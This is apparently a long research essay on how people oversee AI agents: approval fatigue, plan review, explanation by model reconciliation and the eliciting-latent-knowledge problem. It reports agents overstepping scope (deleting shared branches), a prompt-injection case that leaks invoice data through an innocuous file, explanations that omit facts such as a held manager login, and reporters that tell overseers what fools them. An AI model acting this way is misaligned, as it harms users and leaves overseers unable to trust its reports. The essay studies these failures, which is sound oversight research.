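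The Strasbourg case closely resembles an agent's report that leaves something out. The display was accurate, as is "linked 9 pairs", but neither corrected a wrong expectation. The shop's agent is also in something like a mode, since it treats each tax number as a customer and interprets every later instruction that way. In both settings, reliability can make people less watchful. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that usually works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent.

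But a cockpit has a fixed set of modes that designers documented and pilots study in training. Nobody has a list of all the ways an agent might interpret "customer", so there is no indicator or manual to check. The agent may also adopt an interpretation without recording that it made a choice.

The parallel partly extends to false models. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines flight approaching Amsterdam caused the automatic throttle to cut power as though the aircraft were about to land. The throttle responded correctly to a wrong height, much as an agent may report 212 merges because the database confirmed them. But pilots can check a second altimeter, while an agent's user often has no independent reading unless someone arranges one.

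The comparison with a mode display doesn't hold for overstatement. The display takes its reading directly from the flight system, which is not rewarded for how well the flight appears to be going. An agent's report is written by the same model that did the work, and its training may have rewarded work that only looked successful.

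## When users cannot judge the actions they approve

An approval request, unlike a report, reaches users while they can still stop the action. The agent pauses, shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Bansal and colleagues want users to be able to correct misconceptions before an agent does anything irrevocable, and the approval request is often their last chance to do so.

An approval prompt relies on the user being able to tell from a command what it will change, but the command often doesn't contain that information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks like a routine installation, but a user who approves it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

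To judge an action, the user may also need to know what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the sending tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. To notice the violation, the user would have to connect the attachment with the copying of the raw rows several actions earlier.

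### Right actions that look wrong

Suppose the shop's user stays up and reviews each step. Some customer records have no tax number, so the agent asks to open a folder of old invoices and look the numbers up. The user only wanted a tidy customer list, so the request to read financial documents seems intrusive, and they refuse. The agent uses postal addresses instead and asks to merge two records that share one. The user expected this kind of step and approves it, but the records belong to two different lodgers, who are now listed as one customer.

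Both mistakes were reasonable given the user's model of the task. The user didn't know that tax numbers were missing, so they couldn't tell what the invoices were for, and they didn't know that two customers lived at that address. They refused the harmless request because it looked wrong, and that refusal led to the harmful request, which looked routine.

Approval works better when the user has the relevant knowledge and the request describes the action in those terms. Suppose an agent mistakes salespeople's names in a "region" column for invalid entries. If it asks to correct 40 invalid entries in that column, the user will recognize the names and stop it, but they probably won't if it asks to run a script that makes the same change.

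Many developers judge requests by whether they fit the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't align with the task, and 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These are sensible defences against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but they would also keep the agent away from the invoices, because users judge the fit by their own understanding of the task. That judgment is least reliable when the agent has learned something the user hasn't.

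### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people catch a bad request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, caught the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

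In real use of Claude Code, users reject only 3% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would reject few of them. But late in their sessions, the testers rejected a dangerous command almost as rarely as ordinary users reject any command. The two groups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that by then the content of a prompt had little effect on whether testers approved it.

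Anthropic published these figures when it replaced most approval prompts with an automated check by default, so it stood to benefit if manual approval looked ineffective. It also decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and its post doesn't list those commands.

### Inattention or missing knowledge

The decline over a session points to inattention, because 50 prompts don't make people forget what a destructive command does. But part of the decline may have occurred because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest all along. About 83% approved the command even early on, when they had little reason to be tired.

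The testers may also have thought nothing was at stake, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Testers who reasoned this way would have approved the command even if they had read and understood it. In that case, 13.6% would be too low an estimate for people working on systems they care about.

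Still, developers describe similar habits in their daily work. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so developers are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

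Users' lack of knowledge matters more when the harm isn't visible in the command. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, with 20 people using each of four displays. Each person made only 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, so fatigue can't have affected the results much.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
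| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Reviewers who had more information approved far fewer unsafe requests. Many of the wrong approvals therefore came from missing information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. It cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Reviewers also rejected more harmless requests as they got more information, so some of the improvement may be general caution. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers wrongly approved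 7 of 30 requests with each of the two fuller displays.

Giving users the information they lack also takes up their attention. At the median times in the table, 50 decisions would take about 14 minutes with short descriptions and 32 minutes with the full log. Few people would keep that up all day, so an interface that helps users understand the actions they approve can also make them less attentive.

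*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of finished work, found signs of both problems. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent, and in some tasks the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1% and the six beginners 16.7%, which suggests that knowledge matters, although both groups were small. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

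Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This is consistent with an attention problem, though fixing a defect also takes time. Participants' confidence did little to identify failures, since in 79% of the failures with a rating, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

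If the commands were as obvious as Anthropic reports, closer attention would probably have protected many of its testers. It wouldn't help the shop's user, who couldn't learn about the lodgers from the words "merge these two records", however carefully they read them.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. It also includes choices that are still open, such as whether to count customers by household or by tax number. By the time the agent asks to merge two records, it has already made that choice.

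Less flattering explanations are also possible. Plans come up less often than commands, so users have less chance to tire of them. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes, or because reading it gave them a better idea. Anthropic's figures don't show which explanation is right. In the table above, unsafe approvals fell when the display added the user's instruction, which weakly supports the idea that users judge better when they see their own intent. But the display added the log at the same time, so the instruction may not have caused the drop.

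A 39% rejection rate doesn't show that users reject the right plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an assistant on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Three of the assistant's plans were flawed. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan to produce a correct result.

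One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it would miss one of them. The plan covered everything the user had asked for, and only someone who remembered from the tutorial how the assistant turned steps into actions could spot the flaw.

Other participants could edit the plans, and 104 of 121 changed at least one. Their edits slightly improved the currency plan, from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but lowered the scores of the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

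Participants did better when the error involved terms they understood. In a task about a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was correct for 6% of people who let the assistant run and 23% of those who reviewed each step. These tasks used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and the researchers had fixed the right answers in advance. Real users know their own goals, so they should judge a plan better than these participants did.

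The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in the inputs. The shop's user might have good reason to approve "merge duplicate customers" and still never learn that the agent was matching people by address.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, where 48 people supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but these strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct problematic actions as much once those actions were visible. Intervention depended partly on whether people could recognize that a risky moment needed their judgement.

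Users can accept a wrong answer because the agent's process looks sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a web agent that lets users edit its plan, approve important actions and watch it work. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In the later studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

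The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (Hedges' g of −0.65, a medium effect), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85, a large effect). With so few participants, these estimates are imprecise, but the rise in confidence is a reason not to judge a review screen by how well users say it works.

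### What an overseer can learn from an approval

An approval in a log shows an auditor or manager that a request appeared and someone clicked yes, but it is weak evidence that the action was safe. Suppose that 1 request in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 86.4% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did, and 97% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved request is dangerous is about 0.9%, barely below the original 1%. With the approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured, it is about 0.6% for a short description and 0.3% when the display states the consequence. A rejection is more informative, raising the chance to about 4% on the first set of figures. These estimates mix data from different groups of people, and Hossain's reviewers, who saw an unsafe request half the time, were probably more alert than users who rarely see one.

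A user's yes also doesn't define the scope of their consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Nothing showed that either user had agreed to these deletions. Earlier approvals of similar actions don't settle the matter either. The shop's user may have approved 30 merges of identical records, but that is little evidence that they would accept merging the records of two lodgers.

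Salerno and colleagues warn that agents shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may come from fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. The shop's user meant "don't read my invoices", but the agent acted as though they had also agreed to do without the tax numbers.

Users can sincerely approve actions that go beyond their original request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and averaged about eight seconds per decision. Their approvals varied with the action, as 88.2% allowed a call to the airport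 to confirm a flight but only 20.6% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. About a third allowed the assistant to read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan distinguishes what the task authorized from what the person wanted. Someone who approved the airport call may have wanted the help, so not every approval of overreach is a mistake. But the log would look the same whether the person welcomed the action or wasn't paying attention.

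Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which suggests they wanted to decide case by case. When the assistant did ask, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% among participants who decided on every action. The comparison is exploratory, because Yan added some of these participants later without random assignment, and their own rules determined which requests they saw. Even so, wanting to be asked is poor evidence that a person will refuse actions they didn't request.

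## Model reconciliation, or explaining only the differences that matter

The shop's user refused to let the agent open the old invoices because they didn't know that some tax numbers were missing. One sentence telling them so would probably have changed their answer. But the agent could have offered thousands of other facts, and Hossain and colleagues found that people who get more information take longer over each decision. Since 2017, researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions, have studied how an agent can pick out the few facts that matter. In their approach, called model reconciliation, the agent explains a plan by correcting only those parts of the user's model that make the plan look wrong.

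### What counts as an explanation

Earlier planning programs explained a plan by showing that it was correct according to their own model of the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy, which helps an expert who is debugging the program but not someone whose model of the task is different. In the paper's account, the agent chooses the best plan according to its own model, and the user judges that plan according to theirs. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, and it fully succeeds if the plan is then the best one in that model too.

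A model here is a complete description of a planning problem, including the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must hold before anyone can take it. The total cost of plan π according to model M is cost(π, M), and the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal in M is best(M). A plan that doesn't work in M has infinite cost. Let A be the agent's model and U the user's. The agent picks a plan π with cost(π, A) = best(A). The plan needs explaining when cost(π, U) > best(U), meaning the user thinks there is a cheaper plan or that this one won't work.

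The method breaks both models into small statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm", and compares the two lists. Each correction adds or removes one statement so that U agrees with A on that point. A set of corrections E is *complete* if cost(π, U + E) = best(U + E). The set of all differences between the models is always complete but may be very large. A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest complete set.

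A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with the Fetch robot, which may topple if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Its tucking action does both. Someone who expects the robot to just drive off will find the tucking pointless until they learn that driving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that driving also requires a lowered torso, but don't know that tucking lowers it, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to skip a step.

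A *monotonic* explanation stays complete whatever further true corrections the user receives, and the *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest of these. For the Fetch, it tells the user that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers the torso. It leaves out the fact about the tucked arm, which is in the minimally complete explanation. The minimally complete explanation is therefore not always part of the minimally monotonic one, although it is never larger.

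### Records 17 and 58 as a planning problem

Suppose the agent can deal with records 17 and 58 in three ways, any of which would meet its goal of resolving the shared email address. An ordinary merge costs 1 unit of effort, a merge with a manager's override costs 2, and linking the records costs 3. The user has now seen that the tax numbers differ but takes this for a typing error. They know that an audit is under way and that an override needs a manager login. They don't know three other facts:

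- (a) An ordinary merge requires matching tax numbers.
- (b) The agent has a manager login.
- (c) An audit blocks overrides.

In the agent's model, both kinds of merge are impossible, so linking takes the least effort. In the user's model, an ordinary merge would work and take a third of the effort. The table shows which option the user would expect to take the least effort after each possible explanation.

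| Facts the agent gives | Cheapest option in the user's model | Does linking look best? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, (b), (c), or (b) and (c) | Ordinary merge, 1 | No |
| (a) | Linking, 3 | Yes |
| (a) and (b) | Override merge, 2 | No |
| (a) and (c) | Linking, 3 | Yes |
| (a), (b) and (c) | Linking, 3 | Yes |

Fact (a) alone is the minimally complete explanation, but it works only because the user wrongly thinks the agent has no manager login. If the user later learns (b), an override at 2 looks better than a link at 3, and they may wonder why the agent didn't use it. Learning (c) would answer that question, because the audit blocks overrides whether or not the agent has the login. The minimally monotonic explanation is therefore (a) with (c).

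The agent could write, "I linked 17 and 58 because the software won't merge records with different tax numbers." That would be enough to answer a passing question. In a report the user may reread weeks later, it would be worth adding "and the audit blocks overrides".

### The search and its cost

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the user's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. It finds the best plan for each corrected model and stops at the first model in which the agent's plan is best. Among explanations of equal size, it starts with corrections to the actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user expects. In the shop, the user expects an ordinary merge, so the program would try (a) first and finish after checking two models.

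The search for a monotonic explanation starts instead from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of corrections that the agent can safely withhold. If withholding a set makes the plan look wrong, the program rules out every larger set that contains it. In the shop, withholding either (a) or (c) makes the plan look wrong, but withholding (b) does not. The program would check four of the eight possible models and return (a) and (c).

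Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems, deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's model to create the user's. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, the minimally complete explanations contained two or three corrections and the monotonic ones three to five. In a set of delivery problems with five differences, both kinds contained four or five corrections, so they left out at most one difference.

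Search time is a bigger obstacle. In another block-stacking test, the search on two of the four problems took about 18 seconds when the models had three differences and nearly two hours when they had ten. The researchers tried a faster version that replaces the full search for an optimal plan with a few simple checks. On two delivery problems, it returned three corrections when the minimum was five, so those explanations must have been incomplete.

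### Choosing a plan the user already expects

An agent can avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the user, which planning researchers call an explicable plan. That isn't possible here, because the user expects an ordinary merge of records 17 and 58 and the software doesn't allow it.

The agent can also compromise by choosing its plan and explanation together. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes an algorithm called MEGA that does this by minimizing the number of corrections plus α times the plan's extra cost, where α sets the weight given to efficiency. The plan must work in the agent's model and be the best one in the user's corrected model.

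Suppose the audit is over, so the override works and is the agent's lowest-cost option. The agent has to explain both (a) and (b) to make the override look best, for a total of 2. Linking has a cost 1 higher than the override but requires explaining only (a), for a total of 1 + α. The agent therefore links the records if α is below 1 and uses the override if α is above 1.

MEGA is useful when explanations are hard to send, as for a robot on Mars with a weak radio link. But when the agent links the records and explains only (a), the user wrongly concludes that linking was the most efficient option. This happens even though the agent didn't lie and the algorithm worked as its designers intended.

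### Experiments with people

A second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), tested the approach on people using maps of a building after a disaster. In the first experiment, 22 people played the robot inside the building. Each had an accurate map with a planned route, and a teammate's outdated map that they could correct. For each of 12 maps, they had to convince the teammate that the route would work and was the best available.

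Twelve participants could give as much information as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference. The other ten were told to give as little as they needed, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. So people can produce such explanations, but these participants did so mainly when asked. The maps had few differences, and nobody was short of time. Participants were also more confident that their corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added written notes, some of which compared the costs of different routes.

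Some participants left out facts that a teammate could infer from the robot's success, such as that a corridor was clear. Leaving them out may shorten explanations of finished work, but it is risky in the shop because a user who finds two linked records could infer either that a merge was impossible or that the agent had missed the duplicate.

In the second experiment, 27 people took the role of the commander outside, who had the outdated map. The robot proposed a route, and they had to decide whether it was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Those who asked for explanations usually judged the route correctly. But whenever the explanation was complete, the route was the robot's best, so someone who trusted the robot without asking would also have been right. The results for partial explanations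 are more convincing, because participants usually gave the right answer even though these explanations sometimes couldn't prove that a route was the best.

The experiment also showed that doing what the user expects can be inefficient. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the routes people already expected had a cost of 16 and needed none.

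Even when the route was the expected one, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. Nothing in their map made the route look wrong, but checking that a route is the best one takes effort, and the scoring rewarded caution. The formal account assumes that users can work out the best plan as well as the agent can, but these participants evidently couldn't always. The study compared different sets of corrections with one another, but not with other kinds of explanation. It had few participants, mostly young men, and the two sides differed only in their maps.

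### When the agent doesn't know what the user thinks

The 2017 account assumes that the agent has the user's model in the same formal language as its own. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the agent actually has only an estimate of the user's version of the problem. If the user already knows about the manager login but the agent's estimate leaves it out, the agent will give (a) alone and fail to convince them. Many other systems make a similar assumption. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) reviewed programs that give people information to help with their own decisions, and all of them assumed that the AI's estimate of the person's model was correct.

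An agent can hedge by choosing an explanation that works for several possible users. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites research from 2018 on such "conformant" explanations. In the shop, (a) convinces only a user who doesn't know about the login, while (a) with (c) convinces either kind. In general, a monotonic explanation also works for anyone who already has some of the missing facts. Hedging this way doesn't protect against a mistake the agent hasn't considered, such as a belief that linked records never receive a statement.

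The agent can also estimate how likely each possibility is. If it estimates an 80% chance that the user doesn't know about the login, explaining (a) has an 80% chance of success. Adding (c) raises this to 100%, so a few more words are probably worthwhile. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, built a program that keeps such probabilities and revises them during a conversation. When someone makes an argument, the program shifts probability towards the models in which the premises are true. If the user replied, "You could have used the manager login," the probability that they know about it might rise from 20% to 90%. The program also learns how far each person tends to misjudge probabilities.

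Tang and colleagues had people debate with an assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event, and analysed data from 184 of them. After each round, participants ranked four views of the venue. In rounds two to four, the personalized program predicted these rankings significantly better than one that treated everyone alike, but in round five it did not. Participants chose their counterarguments from a short list, so their replies were much easier to interpret than ordinary conversation. The experiment tested whether the program could model people's beliefs, but not whether this improved its explanations.

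Another option is to let the user ask questions. In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) propose a dialogue that requires no model of the user in advance. The user asks about a decision and the agent supports it with an argument. Either side can raise a counterargument, and the dialogue ends when the user signals that they understand, whether or not they agree. In the shop, the user would ask why the records are still separate, hear (a), object that the agent could have used an override, and hear (c). They would get each fact when they needed it, but only if they thought to object. The search-game experiment by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz suggests that people often don't notice what is missing from their own mental model.

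### Choosing messages by their effect on the work

Model reconciliation starts with a plan that looks wrong to the user, but an agent may have useful facts even when nobody is puzzled. *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment; Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) scores a message by how much it would change what either side does next. For each fact it could share, the assistant estimates the user's plan with and without that fact. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and subtracts a penalty C for interrupting. It scores questions the same way, by how much the answer would change its own plan. Saying nothing scores 0, and the assistant picks the option with the highest score.

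Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user will merge records 17 and 58 by hand, and that hearing about the tax-number rule would cut this to 10%. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. With C set at 0.5, the message is worth about 1.26, so the assistant sends it. Telling the user that it worked through the list in order of postcode would not change what the user is likely to do, so that message is worth −0.5 and the assistant leaves it out.

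Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in two simulated settings where each partner could see only part of the scene. One was a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, with the two cooks in separate rooms. Average total cost, which included time, messages and a penalty for cold food, was 58.06 for teams using GOMA and 65.05 for teams that sent no messages. An assistant that reported every completed step and regularly asked about the other cook's progress did worse than sending no messages, at 72.0.

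The other setting was a simulated home in which the partners looked for objects such as plates and forks. An assistant built on a language model talked only about its own search and never mentioned objects its partner needed. When 12 people tried the assistants, they stopped paying attention to one that shared random facts. They finished fastest with GOMA and rated it higher than the other assistants.

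The tasks were small, with a fixed list of goals, and most of the facts concerned where things were or how far the work had progressed. GOMA also rewards any change of plan, whether or not the new plan is better. If the agent wrongly believed that the tax numbers matched, it would value telling the user so as highly as if they did. The agent can ask only about things it suspects the user knows, so it would be unlikely to ask about the accountant's phone call.

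### Work that nobody has written down as a formal model

Nobody has listed every precondition and cost of tidying the shop's customer list. A language-model agent has a record of what it has read and done, and it usually doesn't compute the lowest-cost plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* argues that reconciliation doesn't depend on any particular way of representing a model. That is right in principle, but the agent still needs a way to judge whether a given correction would make its plan look best to the user, and the user needs to understand the concepts in the correction.

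Language models can fill part of this gap. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai et al., 2026) uses one to explain the behaviour of a robot arm on a wheelchair. The robot has formal models of familiar objects, the objects it can currently see and the actions available to it, but no model of the user. When the user asks why it can't grasp the "greenish cup", the language model searches the robot's models for the mismatch. That kind of object may be missing from the robot's models, the robot may not currently see it, or it may not be able to do what the user wants with it. The user can also correct the robot, for instance by saying that a drawer is closed when the robot's model lists it as open, and the program then updates the model.

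On 40 recorded situations, run three times each, the explanations were right in every case where the robot couldn't see an object, and in 78.8% of cases where an action had an unmet precondition. Many of the errors came from the language model misreading names. For example, it sometimes took "ikea_bagganas", the product name for a kitchen cabinet in the robot's database, to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of unusual terms raised accuracy on unmet preconditions to 92.4%. One of the researchers and the same language model graded the answers. Besch and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the explanations help the robot's users.

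The user's ability to object matters because the original account only moves the user's model towards the agent's. If the agent's model is wrong, a good explanation passes the mistake on to the user. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, assume that neither side starts with the whole truth. In their design, a language model determines which side lacks a fact, and the exchange continues until each side can predict what the other will do. The user also restates what the robot has told them, to check their understanding. In the shop, this would let the accountant's idea of one statement per household reach the agent. The paper proposes an experiment in which a person and a robot plan a dinner party, but reports no results.

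A user's unstated goals are especially hard to infer. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees. Explaining that the current account was the cheapest way to pay would be accurate but wouldn't help the user.

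To test whether language models can find such hidden goals, Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 planning problems in five domains. They gave each language model the agent's model, the user's mistaken model with the hidden goals left out, and the plan the user expected. None of the language models asked a question unless told to. Qwen3.5-27B did best, but it named exactly the right set of goals in 12% to 52% of problems, depending on the domain.

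The researchers then told the models to ask questions, which another language model answered in the role of the user. This raised Gemma-4-26B's score on block stacking from 13% to 42%, but lowered Qwen3.5-27B's score in its best domain from 52% to 37%. The share of Qwen's answers that included goals the user didn't have rose from 11% to 36%. The simulated user is partly responsible, because it sometimes gave false information and at other times simply listed the goals. These language models are fairly small, and the strongest current ones may do much better. Still, they were given both sides' mental models in writing, which is more than an agent in the shop would have.

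### Enough to persuade

An explanation passes the formal test if the agent's plan then looks best to the user. In the shop, the explanation can pass without mentioning that the agent has a manager login, because the login has no bearing on whether to link records 17 and 58. Both the minimally complete and the monotonic explanations therefore leave it out, even though the user might want to know about the login more than anything else about the night's work, and might revoke it at once.

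Leaving things out of an explanation is often reasonable. Chakraborti and colleagues compare it to a doctor telling a patient less than they would tell another doctor. But the patient can usually rely on the doctor to volunteer anything serious, because the doctor's duties go beyond justifying the treatment. The reconciliation algorithm has no such duty and looks only for the smallest set of facts that makes the plan look right. An agent optimizing only for approval might choose the same set.

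In the 2017 account, every correction must agree with the agent's own model, which rules out deliberate lies. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) points out that without this rule, the agent could sometimes find a shorter explanation by including claims that are false in its own model. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to make its user eat healthily. A more accurate model of the user makes such manipulation easier. Tang and colleagues list more persuasive arguments as a future use of their user model.

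The rule against false corrections doesn't prevent omissions. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the search can prioritize some corrections by giving them different penalties. But as long as every correction has some penalty, the search will never include one that the plan doesn't need. To make sure the user hears about the manager login, developers would need a separate rule that agents always disclose certain facts, such as which accounts they can use.

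## Ideas the user has no words for

Model reconciliation works in the shop because the user already has every concept in the explanation. They may not know that the software won't merge records with different tax numbers, but they know what a tax number is. Suppose instead that the agent groups records by a blend of forty details, such as the rhythm of orders, the spelling of street names and the dates of payments. The groups predict very well which bills the same person will pay, but they match neither households nor tax numbers. If the user asks whether records 17 and 58 are the same customer, correcting a fact won't answer the question, because neither the user's "customer" nor the agent's blend has a counterpart in the other's model.

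### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI protects a diamond from thieves. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good to them. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

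The AI's model presumably includes the swap, since otherwise it couldn't have predicted the video. An obvious remedy is to ask the AI. Christiano and colleagues imagine adding a "reporter", a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope it stays accurate in hard ones.

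Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports the AI's own information about the diamond in human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. Their answers match whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't favour the translator. If people sometimes make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Their answers differ only when the AI's actions would fool a person, which is when the user most needs the truth.

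Translating between an AI's model and a person's is easy if their concepts line up. In one example, the AI's model records what is at each point in space, while the person's has a few options for where a diamond is, such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A short program could check the points and pick the matching option. Translation is much harder if the AI reasons about atoms, or predicts society from principles that never mention individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where a person might not recognize the AI's categories as abstractions at all.

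Christiano and colleagues consider whether people could learn the AI's categories by using AI assistants to speed up human science until people understand whatever the AI does. But they argue that training may acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than science can. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. People could instead adopt the AI's model, but the best model might contain no concept of a "diamond" or a "robber", so they couldn't use it to answer their question.

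Developers could also penalize the human simulator for being complex. This fails if the AI's model is so large that a reporter that translates it would be even more complex than the human simulator. *ELK prize results*, Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter could earn that reward by using the AI's internal state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

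None of this shows that a real system would fail in these ways. The researchers drop a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it would fail, because they want methods that hold up however capable AI becomes. They were also unsure whether this kind of mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Today's language models learn from human writing, so their categories probably overlap with people's much more than the categories of a system that reasons about atoms would.

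An AI system can share some concepts with people even without learning from human examples. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its network's activity.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have ideas that people lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to people. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it evaluates a position.

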